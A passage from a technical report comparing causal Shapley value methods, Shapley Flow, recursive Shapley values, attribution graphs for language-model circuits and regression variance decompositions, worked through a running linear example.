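With noise variances of 1 and 0.5, $X_1$ and $X_2$ have the same variances and correlation as before. The model is still $x_1+2x_2$, which does not use $M$. If $m=4$, the prediction of 8 splits into four pieces of 2 each. One comes directly from $X_1$, another from $X_1$ through $M$ and $X_2$, a third from the part of $M$ that $X_1$ does not explain, and the last from the part of $X_2$ that $M$ does not explain.

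With the inputs set, the six orders give:

| Order | $X_1$ | $M$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1, M, X_2$ | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| $X_1, X_2, M$ | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| $M, X_1, X_2$ | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| $M, X_2, X_1$ | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| $X_2, X_1, M$ | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| $X_2, M, X_1$ | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 2.67 | 1.67 | 3.67 |

$X_1$ gets the mediated 2 units only in the two orders where it comes before both $M$ and $X_2$. If either has already entered, its value is fixed, and setting $X_1$ no longer changes the prediction along that path. On a path with $k$ mediators, the source gets credit only if it enters before all of them. Each of the $k+1$ inputs is equally likely to enter first, so the source gets $1/(k+1)$ of the path's effect on average. Its share is the whole effect for a direct path, a half with one mediator and a third with two.

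The mediators pay for the source's share. After the source has entered, the first mediator to follow cancels the path's effect, and each of the $k$ mediators is equally likely to be that one. So each loses $1/k$ of what the source gains. Let $w_p$ be the product of the coefficients along path $p$, $k_p$ its number of mediators and $x_{s(p)}$ the value of its source, with all inputs measured from their averages. The symmetric causal credit in a linear system is then

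$$\phi_i=\sum_{p\text{ starting at }i}\frac{w_p\,x_i}{k_p+1}-\sum_{p\text{ passing through }i}\frac{w_p\,x_{s(p)}}{k_p(k_p+1)}.$$

For $M$, the path through $X_2$ contributes $4/2=2$ and the path from $X_1$ subtracts $2/6\approx0.33$, leaving about 1.67. A linear system doesn't require the $2^n$ values of $v(S)$, because matrix multiplication can add up the path weights by length.

Only the mediators on a path share the credit for it. In Singal and Michailidis's example, $X_1$ contributes 5 units directly, 2 through $X_2$ and 3 through $X_3$. Each mediated path has one mediator, so $X_1$ gets half the credit for each, giving it $5+1+1.5=7.5$ of the 10 units.

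The rule makes symmetric causal credit depend on how many variables in the chain the analyst has measured. Adding $M$ reduced the credit of $X_1$ from 3 to 2.67, although the model, the prediction and the effect of $X_1$ stayed the same. With ten mediators on the path it would be 2.18, close to the direct effect alone. Cause-first credit avoids this problem for $X_1$, which gets 4 with or without $M$, but $M$ still takes 2 units from $X_2$. Another remedy is to treat $M$ and $X_2$ as one input when assigning credit, which restores the split of 3 for $X_1$ and 5 for the pair.

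### Links of zero strength

Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric values can change abruptly when someone adds a causal arrow that has no effect. Their example is the XOR function, which returns 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. If the inputs are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average output is 0.5, and knowing one input alone leaves it at 0.5. The input that enters second therefore gets all the credit. When the output is 1, averaging over both orders gives each input 0.25.

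Suppose an analyst declares that $X_1$ precedes $X_2$, with a link of strength zero. The data and the model haven't changed, but the order with $X_2$ first is no longer allowed, so the credits become 0 for $X_1$ and 0.5 for $X_2$. Symmetric causal values stay at 0.25 each. Heskes and colleagues also trained 100 neural networks on XOR data at each of several link strengths and found the same discontinuity at zero.

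Credits can't jump like this in a linear model with linear links. The cause-first credit depends only on the total effects and on each input's expected value given its direct causes, and a link with slope zero changes neither. In the running example, the gap between full and no credit is $\alpha\beta_2x_1=4\alpha$, which shrinks continuously to zero as the link weakens and is only 0.04 units at $\alpha=0.01$. The XOR credits jump because the effect of one input depends on the value of the other, so even independent inputs contribute different amounts in different orders. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the split of 4 and 4, though it would apply to a model that multiplies its inputs together.

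### Seasons, dementia and income

Heskes and colleagues tested the conventions on daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., using a model made of decision trees. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, which had similar temperatures (13 and 13.27 degrees) and similar predicted rentals (6,117 and 6,241). Marginal values were almost identical for the two days and mainly credited temperature. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the main seasonal input. Symmetric causal values credited both season and temperature, and differed between the two days.

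In a linear model, the difference arises because temperature has about the same direct effect on both days, but once season is known, 13 degrees should raise the December prediction and lower the October one. Heskes and colleagues prefer the symmetric causal explanation because it balances the two extremes. Their preference is a judgment about what makes a good explanation, since the data contain no correct split to compare with.

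Jullum and colleagues later repeated the analysis with the *shapr* package. The asymmetric causal and asymmetric conditional values were nearly the same, and both often gave season more credit than temperature. The two symmetric versions they plotted, conditional and marginal, gave temperature more credit. Jullum and colleagues describe these results as consistent with the original study, but they left out symmetric causal values, which that study introduced.

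The choice between these values matters less when the inputs are weakly linked. In data on Alzheimer's disease, Heskes and colleagues found only weak dependence between the inputs, and the marginal and symmetric causal values were similar. The asymmetric values still gave more weight to APOE4, a genetic risk factor, because they credited it with all of its effect through amyloid beta, a protein associated with the disease.

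The change was larger in the census study by Frye and colleagues, who trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from 12 inputs. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight inputs, which included education, occupation and marital status. They averaged each input's credits over the data to measure its contribution to the model's accuracy. Sex had a fairly small conditional value but the largest asymmetric value of the 12 inputs, about 3 percentage points of accuracy. The model's accuracy was 85%, and always predicting the larger class would have given 76%, so there was little improvement to divide among the inputs.

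Sex has a large value here because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours and enters before them, so it receives the credit for what it predicts. The large value therefore doesn't show that being female directly lowers the network's prediction. Sex could also be important for income even if its marginal value were small. Because Frye and colleagues used observed inputs, the credit also includes any association between sex and the later inputs that sex didn't cause, such as one created by how people entered the sample.

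They also compared cause-first credits with measured accuracy. They trained a network to detect epileptic seizures from one-second brain recordings with 178 time steps, and let the steps enter in chronological order. The credits fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. They then trained a separate network on each shorter stretch of the recording, and its accuracy closely matched the running total of the credits. So the sum of the credits for the earliest inputs estimates how well those inputs alone can predict the outcome, just as the 4 units for $X_1$ equal the fitted value of a regression on $X_1$.

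The first 25 steps get the credit because they enter first, not because they cause the seizure. Each recording is an arbitrary piece of continuous brain activity, and no part of it is systematically more informative than another. If the recording were run backwards, the last steps would presumably get the credit instead.

### From the model's output to the real outcome

The do-Shapley value, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the same averaging as the symmetric causal value, but can explain an outcome in the world:

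$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* treats the two names as synonyms. The formulas agree if $Y$ is the model's output, but whether the coefficients come from the model or from the world depends on the target.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* illustrates the value function with salaries. Age affects education, and education affects seniority, so setting someone's education changes their expected seniority but not their age.

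The credits of the inputs don't usually add up to a real outcome's full difference from the average, because the outcome also contains noise. If the noise is additive and no hidden cause affects both the outcome and the inputs, the paper proves that the noise can receive the remainder, $y-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\text{its direct causes}]$, as its credit. If the running model describes the real outcome correctly and that outcome is 9, then $X_1$ gets 3, $X_2$ gets 5 and the noise gets 1.

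The same approach can credit variables that aren't inputs to the model, as long as they affect its inputs. If a lender drops $X_1$ and uses the model $f=2x_2$, the marginal credit of $X_1$ is zero, but its do-Shapley credit is 1, half of the 2 units that reach the prediction through $X_2$.

Estimation used to be the main obstacle. Jung and colleagues' method needed a separate formula for each set of inputs, with its own fitted models. The method in the 2025 paper trains one causal model of all the variables and simulates every intervention from it. In tests on simulated data, causal models that fitted the data better also gave more accurate credits, and a linear causal model did poorly because the simulated relationships were not linear. The method still needs the correct diagram and, according to the paper, is sensitive to mistakes in it.

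The program can also skip redundant interventions. In the three-input chain above, setting $M$ and $X_2$ has the same effect as setting $X_2$ alone, since $X_2$ blocks the only path from $M$ to the prediction. The eight sets of inputs therefore require only six distinct interventions, and the program can compute each once and reuse the result. In a test with 100 variables and 1,000 random orders, this reduced the computing time from 26 minutes to 21. The reduction was larger for smaller diagrams, where the same sets recur more often.

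*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) finds all these groups of equivalent sets directly and computes the exact credits in time proportional to the number of groups. That number ranges from about $n$ to $2^n$, depending on the diagram, and reaches $2^n$ when every input has its own direct path to the output, as in a linear model with no zero coefficients. The method therefore helps most with sparse models, such as those Lasso produces, while the path formula also covers dense linear models.

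The 2026 paper also simplifies the check for identifiability. Previously, an analyst might discover halfway through the computation that the data and diagram could not determine the effect of setting a combination of inputs. The paper proves that the effects of setting all combinations are identifiable, without assumptions about the form of the relationships, if and only if the effect of setting each input alone is. Ten inputs therefore require 10 checks instead of 1,024.

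### Settings in *shapr*, and a confusing name

The *shapr* package for R computes all the main versions by changing three arguments. Jullum and colleagues list the settings, which give the following credits for the chain:

| Credit | `asymmetric` | `causal_ordering` | `confounding` | $X_1$ and $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | FALSE | NULL | TRUE | 2 and 6 |
| Symmetric conditional | FALSE | NULL | NULL | 2.25 and 5.75 |
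| Asymmetric conditional | TRUE | $X_1$, then $X_2$ | NULL | 4 and 4 |
| Symmetric causal | FALSE | $X_1$, then $X_2$ | FALSE for each group | 3 and 5 |
| Asymmetric causal | TRUE | $X_1$, then $X_2$ | FALSE for each group | 4 and 4 |

The package always puts the earlier groups first in its asymmetric versions. Reversing the order to get effect-first credits gives 0.5 and 7.5, because the program then treats $X_2$ as the cause.

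Asymmetric values can require far fewer sets of inputs. For the seven bicycle inputs in three groups, only 20 of the 128 possible sets respect the causal order. Causal values work only with the package's simulation methods and can be slow to compute because the program samples the groups one after another. Jullum and colleagues recommend the faster methods based on normal distributions where they fit the data. A Python version, *shaprpy*, also supports causal and asymmetric values, but not parallel computation.

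Papers use "causal Shapley value" for different quantities. Rozenfeld writes "causal (or asymmetric) Shapley values" for the cause-first version, which gives 4 and 4 in the running example, while Heskes and colleagues' symmetric version gives 3 and 5. Rozenfeld recommends the cause-first version because it avoids evaluating a model at impossible inputs, an advantage the symmetric version lacks. In his example of a line that bends at zero, $U$ determines $W$, which is 1 when $U$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The cause-first version gives $W$ zero credit. The symmetric version also includes the order that sets $W$ to 0 while $U$ can still be positive, a combination that never occurs. For the regression model at $u=-2$, this gives $W$ a credit of −0.40.

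## Crediting paths and edges instead of inputs

If each input gets one number, an analyst has to decide which input to credit with the 2 units that pass from $X_1$ through $X_2$. Assigning credit to the edges (arrows) of the causal diagram avoids this decision, because the 2 units count towards both the edge from $X_1$ to $X_2$ and the edge from $X_2$ to the model.

### Every cut sums to 8

Wang and colleagues, who proposed this approach under the name Shapley Flow, first add a noise node to the diagram for each input, representing the part of that input that other inputs don't explain. In the running example, $N_1$ supplies all of $x_1=2$. $N_2$ supplies 2 of the 3 units of $x_2$, and $X_1$ supplies the remaining 1.

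In a linear system, the credit on an arrow is the change at its start, times the arrow's coefficient, times the total effect of its end on the prediction:

| Arrow | Change at its start | Coefficient | Total effect of its end, per unit | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N_1\to X_1$ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| $X_1\to f$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $X_1\to X_2$ | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| $N_2\to X_2$ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
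| $X_2\to f$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The total flow into an input equals the total flow out of it, a property called flow conservation. For $X_1$, 4 flows in and 2 + 2 flows out. For $X_2$, 2 + 4 flows in and 6 flows out.

A cut divides the diagram into an upstream part, which contains the noise nodes, and a downstream part, which contains the prediction, with no arrow running back upstream. Wang and colleagues call it an explanation boundary, because one can regard everything downstream of it as "the model". The example has three cuts:

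| Position of the cut | Arrows that cross it | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the noise nodes | $N_1\to X_1$ (4), $N_2\to X_2$ (4) | 8 |
| Between $X_1$ and $X_2$ | $X_1\to f$ (2), $X_1\to X_2$ (2), $N_2\to X_2$ (4) | 8 |
| Just before the prediction | $X_1\to f$ (2), $X_2\to f$ (6) | 8 |

The cut after the noise nodes gives the full-credit split of 4 and 4, and the cut before the prediction gives the no-credit split of 2 and 6. Wang and colleagues conclude that both conventions describe a model correctly but put the model's boundary in different places. I think this is the most useful idea in their paper, though no cut gives the half-credit split of 3 and 5, which is the average of the other two. Conditional Shapley values also fit only if the diagram is redrawn with an extra, imputed copy of every input.

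The double counting from the first section also returns if someone converts the arrows back into one number per input. Wang and colleagues define an input's importance as the sum of its outgoing arrows, which gives 4 for $X_1$ and 6 for $X_2$. These add up to 10 again, since additivity holds across a cut and not across the list of inputs.

Measuring another mediator has less effect on the credit carried by arrows than on shared credit. Suppose an analyst again inserts $M$, with $m=4$, between $X_1$ and $X_2$. The arrow from $X_1$ to $M$ carries 2, as the arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$ did before, and the arrows into the prediction still carry 2 and 6. Under the half-credit convention, the same change lowered the credit of $X_1$ from 3 to 2.67.

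### Shapley Flow step by step

For linear systems, the table above is enough. Shapley Flow extends it to any model by treating the diagram as a network that passes messages along its arrows. Every node starts at its baseline value, and until an arrow transmits, its target is computed from the source's old value. The method updates the network in depth-first order, following each change all the way to the prediction before starting another.

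With the baseline at 0, one run on the running example goes as follows:

1. $N_1$ raises $X_1$ from 0 to 2.
2. $X_1$ has two outgoing arrows. Along the arrow to the prediction, the new value raises $f$ from 0 to 2. Both arrows on this path, $N_1\to X_1$ and $X_1\to f$, get 2.
3. Along the other arrow, the new value raises $X_2$ to 1, which immediately raises $f$ from 2 to 4. All three arrows on this path get 2.
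4. $N_2$ raises $X_2$ from 1 to 3, which raises $f$ from 4 to 8. Both arrows on this path get 4.

Adding up each arrow's credits gives the numbers in the table. The full method repeats the run for every order in which a node's outgoing arrows can transmit and averages the results.

The averaging matters when arrows can substitute for each other. Wang and colleagues describe a model that returns 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. If both inputs go from 0 to 1, removing either arrow alone doesn't change the output, so a method that removed one arrow at a time would give both zero credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each arrow half the credit. In a linear system, every order gives the same credits, so a single run is exact.

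The depth-first rule keeps the cuts consistent. Suppose $X_2$ updated the prediction only after both $X_1$ and $N_2$ had reached it. The prediction would jump by 6 in one step, and we couldn't tell from the run how much of the jump came along the arrow from $X_1$. An analyst who treated $X_2$ and the prediction as one black box couldn't observe the delay. Wang and colleagues construct a game in which allowing such delays gives the same arrow positive credit under one cut and zero under another. Their boundary consistency axiom rules this out by requiring an arrow that crosses two cuts to have the same credit under both.

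The other three axioms are familiar from the Shapley value. The credits across any cut must sum to the prediction minus the baseline, an arrow that never affects the prediction gets zero credit, and the credits for a linear combination of models are the same linear combination of each model's credits. Wang and colleagues prove that Shapley Flow is the only method that satisfies all four axioms. Flow conservation follows from them, because moving a cut past a node replaces the node's incoming arrows with its outgoing ones without changing the total credit.

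In practice one also has to find the values of the noise nodes. For a numerical input, the noise is the actual value minus the value that a fitted model predicts from the input's causes, here $3-0.5\times2=2$. Categories can't be subtracted this way, so Wang and colleagues treat a person's category as if a random number between 0 and 1 had determined it. If the fitted model gives the actual category a probability of 0.3, that number must have fallen in an interval of length 0.3. They draw several numbers from that interval and average the resulting credits.

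### Recursive Shapley values

Singal and Michailidis instead start from flow conservation. Their recursive Shapley value works down from the top of the diagram, dividing each node's credit among its outgoing arrows.

Credit assignment starts with the sources, which in the running example are $X_1$ and $N_2$. ($N_1$ is unnecessary because $X_1$ has no other cause.) The ordinary Shapley value gives each source 4 of the 8 units. The next step is to calculate how much credit $X_1$ would have received if some of its outgoing arrows had been inactive, transmitting only its baseline value. $X_1$ would have received 0 with both arrows inactive, 2 with only one active, and 4 with both active. Treating the two arrows as players in this game gives each a Shapley value of 2. $N_2$ and $X_2$ have only one outgoing arrow each, so $N_2$'s arrow carries all 4 units that reach $N_2$, and $X_2$'s arrow carries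 all 6 that reach $X_2$.

In the first section's example, where $X_2=2X_1$, $X_3=3X_1$ and $Y=5X_1+X_2+X_3$, the source $X_1$ starts with all 10 units of credit. Removing the arrow to $X_2$ would lower its credit by 2, removing the direct arrow to $Y$ would lower it by 5, and removing the arrow to $X_3$ would lower it by 3, so these are the amounts the three paths carry.

Singal and Michailidis prove that this is the only method satisfying four axioms:

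- Flow conservation: the arrows out of the sources' side carry the whole change in the outcome, and what enters any later node also leaves it.
- Flow symmetry: two arrows out of the same node carry equal flow if they always make the same difference to that node's credit.
- Flow nullity: an arrow that never makes a difference to its node's credit carries nothing.
- Flow linearity: if one adds two such games together, the flows add up as well.

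They average over the noise and explain how the average outcome changes when the sources move. Moving $X_1$ from 0 to 2 then raises the expected prediction by only 4, half of it along each path. Explaining all 8 units requires treating $N_2$ as a source, as above, which means inferring its value for the individual case. The method allows this, but the noise may be unobserved.

In a linear system, both methods reduce to Wright's path coefficients, because the amount an arrow adds doesn't depend on which other arrows are active, so every order yields the same number. Singal and Michailidis also give a quick way to compute the credits. One pass down the diagram finds the change at each node, another pass back up finds each node's total effect, and the products are the credits. The computation time grows in proportion to the number of nodes and arrows.

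### When paths interact

The averaging matters when the effect of one path depends on another. Singal and Michailidis illustrate this with $Y=X_1X_2$, where $X_2=X_1$. When $X_1$ goes from 0 to 1, $Y$ goes from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1.

Pearl's natural direct effect is the change in the output when $X_1$ changes and $X_2$ keeps its baseline value, which here is $1\times0-0\times0=0$. His natural indirect effect is the change in the output when $X_1$ keeps its baseline value on the direct path and $X_2$ changes as it would have in response to $X_1$, which is $0\times1-0\times0=0$. Both effects are zero although the total effect is 1, because each definition holds one path at its baseline and the output changes only when both paths change.

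The sum can also be too large in magnitude. For the change from 1 to 0, the total effect is −1, but the natural direct and indirect effects are each −1 and sum to −2. The mismatch is caused by the interaction between $X_1$ and $X_2$, not by nonlinearity alone. In $Y=X_1^2+X_2$, which is nonlinear but has no interaction, the two effects add up to the total for every change, as they do in any linear model.

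The direct and mediated effects add up to the total if one measures the direct effect first and then lets the mediator change. But in the change from 0 to 1, this order gives the whole unit to the mediated path, and the reverse order gives it all to the direct path. The recursive Shapley value averages the two orders and gives each path ½, as does Shapley Flow. This split is reasonable, but it is a convention, because a product has no separate direct part. The natural effects are better for finding out what happens if one path breaks, though one can also compute that case directly.

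The two flow methods can also disagree. Suppose $A$ and $B$ each go from 0 to 1, $M=A+B$, $K=M$, and the outcome is $Y=M^2K$, which rises from 0 to 8. The recursive Shapley value assigns 4 to each arrow out of $M$, because $Y$ would stay at 0 if either arrow were missing. Shapley Flow updates $M$ twice, once for each source, and its average over runs assigns 5 to the direct arrow from $M$ to $Y$ and 3 to the arrow from $M$ to $K$. Both uniqueness proofs hold because they use different axioms, so uniqueness doesn't determine which method to use for a nonlinear model.

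### The linear benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested Shapley Flow against three single-number methods on linear models. One data set was the nutrition survey in which conditional credit had made age look protective. The other was synthetic, from a random diagram with ten nodes, in which each possible arrow was present with probability 0.5 and had a normally distributed coefficient. They computed each method's error on 1,000 test cases and averaged over the cases and the nodes of the diagram:

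| Method | Direct, nutrition | Direct, synthetic | "Indirect", nutrition | "Indirect", synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Conditional | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On census income data, the same test gave smaller errors but again none for Shapley Flow.

These results are less decisive than they look, because the benchmark scores every method against two quantities that Shapley Flow was built to produce. The target for the direct effect is the input's coefficient times the change in the input. The target for the "indirect" effect is the change in the output when an intervention moves the input to its new value, which this report calls the total effect. Shapley Flow reports the first as the credit on the arrow from the input to the model, and the second as the sum of the credits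 on all the input's outgoing arrows.

In the running example, the direct targets are 2 and 6 and the total targets are 4 and 6. No single number for $X_1$ can equal both 2 and 4. The mean errors over the two inputs are:

| Credit | $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Error against direct effects | Error against total effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2 and 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Symmetric conditional | 2.25 and 5.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
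| Symmetric causal | 3 and 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Asymmetric | 4 and 4 | 2 | 1 |

Every row has the same error against the total effects. The effects sum to 10 but the credits have to sum to 8, so the errors must add up to at least 2 however one divides the credit. The benchmark penalises the other methods for being additive over inputs, which Shapley Flow's totals are not.

Wang and colleagues aptly call the tests sanity checks. The zeros show that the program computes what it should on linear models, but not that its diagram was right. Nobody intervened on the people in the nutrition survey, so the targets for the total effect also had to come from an assumed diagram, which the researchers describe as an oversimplification.

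*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues more broadly that, for time-series models, no method that gives each input a single score can be faithful to the graph of dependencies. It sets two conditions: models that agree on all inputs that can occur must get the same scores, and an input must score zero if it is independent of the output once the other inputs are known. Marginal values fail the first condition, as Rozenfeld's regression and decision tree show, and conditional values fail the second whenever they credit an unused input.

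Giving each input a single number works better in the running example than that argument suggests. The example's noise lets every combination of inputs occur, so the marginal credits of 2 and 6 satisfy both conditions, but they don't include the mediated effect.

### What the extra detail reveals, and what it costs

The nutrition survey provides better evidence for crediting arrows than the benchmark does. In one case, Wang and colleagues compared a white 42-year-old with a Black 35-year-old reference person. Race had a marginal credit of −0.06 and an asymmetric credit of −0.24. Either number alone could mislead, but the credits on the arrows showed that the two differed because, under the assumed diagram, race also affected the prediction through blood pressure, serum magnesium and blood protein. In the census income data, age and sex each had direct and mediated influences of opposite signs,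 averaged over 1,000 cases. The single-number methods ranked the inputs similarly and did not show this.

Crediting paths and edges requires a complete causal diagram, with a fitted relationship for every arrow. The grouped ordering that *shapr* accepts is not enough, because it doesn't specify which arrows exist within a group. Wang and colleagues leave partly known diagrams to future work. They argue that other attribution methods also rely on causal assumptions, but leave them unstated. That's true, but a method that reports direct effects can describe the model correctly without any assumption about the arrows between inputs.

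Some arrows in a diagram depend on those assumptions more than others. Suppose the true link slope is 0.3 rather than 0.5, as in the earlier example of a hidden cause. The arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$ then carries 1.2 instead of 2, and the arrow from $N_2$ carries 4.8 instead of 4. The arrows into the prediction still carry 2 and 6, since their credits don't depend on the link slope. A user who doubts the diagram can therefore trust the arrows into the prediction and treat the rest as provisional.

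Crediting edges also produces a longer output. A model with 18 inputs can have 153 arrows among the inputs, 18 into the prediction and 18 from the noise nodes, so there can be up to 189 credits instead of 18. Wang and colleagues plotted only the ten largest. For nonlinear models they also had to sample the orders, and used 10,000 for each method.

### Attribution graphs inside language models

The diagram is easier to draw when its arrows describe a computation instead of the world. Researchers studying the internals of language models can get the arrows from the program itself, although they first have to make it locally linear.

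Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, do this in two stages. First, they replace the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that process information at a single word position, with a trained substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder has many "features", internal units that are often active on a recognisable concept. Only a few features are active at once. Then, for one prompt, they freeze the normalisation factors and the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between positions. They also add error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

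After this, the input to every active feature is a weighted sum of earlier nodes. An attribution graph has an arrow from each source $s$ to each target $t$ that it feeds directly, with the value

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ the weight between them. This is the direct credit $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ with a baseline of zero. An error node plays a role similar to $N_2$, since it affects later nodes but has no incoming arrows.

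To find the influence of one node on another along all paths, Ameisen and colleagues add up the powers of a matrix. If $A$ holds the strength of every arrow, then $A^2$ holds the sums over paths with two arrows, $A^3$ those with three, and so on:

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I.$$

The formula works for path coefficients too. Put the nodes of the running example in the order $X_1, N_2, X_2, f$, with targets in the rows and sources in the columns, and enter the signed coefficients:

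$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0.5&1&0&0\\1&0&2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0.5&1&0&0\\2&2&2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last row of $B$ contains each node's total effect on the prediction per unit. Multiplying these effects by the nodes' values of 2, 2 and 3 gives 4 for $X_1$, 4 for $N_2$ and 6 for $X_2$, the same as the flow out of each node.

Ameisen and colleagues start from the arrow values $A_{s\to t}$ instead of the signed coefficients, take absolute values, and divide each node's incoming arrows by their sum. The division is necessary because arrow values already include the activations. In the running example, the arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$ has value 1 and the arrow from $X_2$ to the prediction has value 6, so their product is 6, although the path carries only 2. After normalising, $X_1$ supplies 1/3 of $X_2$, and $X_2$ supplies 3/4 of the prediction.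 The product is now 1/4, and a quarter of the prediction of 8 is the correct 2 units. The influence scores are 1/2 for $X_1$, 1/2 for $N_2$ and 3/4 for $X_2$, which are the flows of 4, 4 and 6 as shares of the prediction.

Absolute values break this match when contributions have different signs. Suppose the model is instead $f=-x_1+2x_2$, so that the prediction is 4. The direct path from $X_1$ carries −2 and the mediated path +2, so the total effect of $X_1$ is zero. With absolute values, the influence of $X_1$ is still 1/2. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative values to zero as an alternative, which would make the influence 1/3. Keeping the signs would give the correct zero here, but if a node's incoming contributions nearly cancelled, their shares would be enormous.

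Influence scores omit the sign of an effect, which is acceptable for pruning, their main use in Ameisen and colleagues' work, because a node with two strong, opposing paths is worth keeping. The graphs can have millions of arrows. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the arrows that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of arrows by a factor of 500. The scores of all nodes don't sum to 1, because nodes on the same path share the same flow.

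They also checked the scores by switching features off in the original model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. For effects on the model's output, influence was a better predictor than the direct arrows alone. A rank correlation supports using the scores to order nodes, which is all that pruning requires, but it gives little information about the size of an effect.

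Freezing the attention patterns removes all effects that pass through them. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but not to the matching word "Aunt", which is probably why the model attended to that position. "Aunt" gets no credit for any effect it has through the attention pattern, much as season gets none under the marginal method. Error nodes can also account for much of the influence on the output. In one published graph, their share was 39%, and the rest came from the token embeddings, which represent the words of the prompt.

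Later work has mostly applied the same method to different models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that takes images as well as text, and describes the graph as a complete additive explanation of how earlier representations influence later ones. This description is accurate for the arrows into a single node, but not for a list of influence scores. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same pruning thresholds of 80% and 98%, while *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses 80% for features and 95% for arrows. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and building the graphs.

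*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the path sums to an image generator and compares them with the effects of switching features off in the original model. It reports about as much agreement as the earlier language-model result. It notes that the predicted influence has no units but the measured effect does, so the comparison can test only whether larger scores go with larger effects.

The choice of output matters when comparing two graphs. Ameisen and colleagues average the influence over several candidate next words, weighted by their probabilities. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) studies models before and after an edit to a stored fact, which changes those probabilities. It therefore traces a single word with a weight of 1 in each graph, the original answer before the edit and the new answer after it. Each score is then a feature's share of one word's attribution, so the scores can be compared across the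 two graphs.

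## Dividing explained variance over a whole data set

The credits so far explain one prediction at a time. Statisticians met the same problem earlier, when they asked how much each input of a regression contributes to the variation across a whole data set. In the running example, both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation $\rho$ is 0.5, so the variance of the prediction $f=x_1+2x_2$ is

$$7=\underbrace{1}_{\beta_1^2}+\underbrace{4}_{\beta_2^2}+\underbrace{2}_{2\beta_1\beta_2\rho}.$$

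The first term belongs to $X_1$ and the second to $X_2$. The third arises because the two inputs tend to be high together, and neither produces it alone. Statisticians usually divide $R^2$, the fraction of an outcome's variance that a regression explains, but dividing the 7 units gives the same proportions.

### Seven answers for two inputs

The variance an input explains, one possible measure of its importance, depends on which inputs are already in the regression. With the single-input slopes of 2 and 2.5 from earlier, $X_1$ alone explains 4 units and $X_2$ alone explains 6.25. If the other input is already present, $X_1$ adds only 0.75 and $X_2$ adds 3.

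| Measure | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared coefficient times variance | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Entered first | 4 | 6.25 | 10.25 |
| Entered last | 0.75 | 3 | 3.75 |
| LMG (average over orders) | 2.375 | 4.625 | 7 |
| Pratt's measure | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Causes first | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| PMVD | 1.4 | 5.6 | 7 |

Only the last four measures divide the variance completely. LMG is named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who proposed it in 1980. It takes the variance an input adds when it enters the model and averages this over all possible orders of entry, which makes it a Shapley value. Grömping (2007) recounts in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* that many researchers reinvented it. One group arrived at it from game theory two decades after it was first proposed.

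Pratt's measure multiplies an input's coefficient by its covariance with the prediction, which gives $1\times2=2$ and $2\times2.5=5$ for the two inputs. Hoffman proposed it in 1960, and Pratt derived it from axioms in 1987.

PMVD, short for proportional marginal variance decomposition, is Feldman's proposal from 2005. It averages over orders as LMG does, but with unequal weights. The weight of an order is proportional to

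$$L=\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{\text{variance still unexplained after the first } i \text{ inputs}}.$$

If $X_1$ enters first, 3 units remain unexplained, so $L=1/3$. If $X_2$ enters first, 0.75 remains, so $L=4/3$. The two orders therefore get weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and the share of $X_1$ is $0.2\times4+0.8\times0.75=1.4$. With more inputs, the weights can concentrate on very few orders. In one of Grömping's examples, which has three correlated inputs with coefficients of 4, 1 and 0.3, the order from largest to smallest coefficient gets 83% of the weight, compared with a sixth under LMG.

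With two inputs, these three measures all start from 1 and 4 and differ in what they do next. Pratt's measure gives each input half of the 2 units of covariance. PMVD divides them in the ratio 1 to 4, so $X_1$ gets 0.4 and $X_2$ gets 1.6. LMG also gives each input half, but then moves a further amount from the input with the larger direct contribution to the other. When both variances are 1, this amount is

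$$\tfrac12(\beta_2^2-\beta_1^2)\rho^2=0.375.$$

### Shapley effects and negative shares

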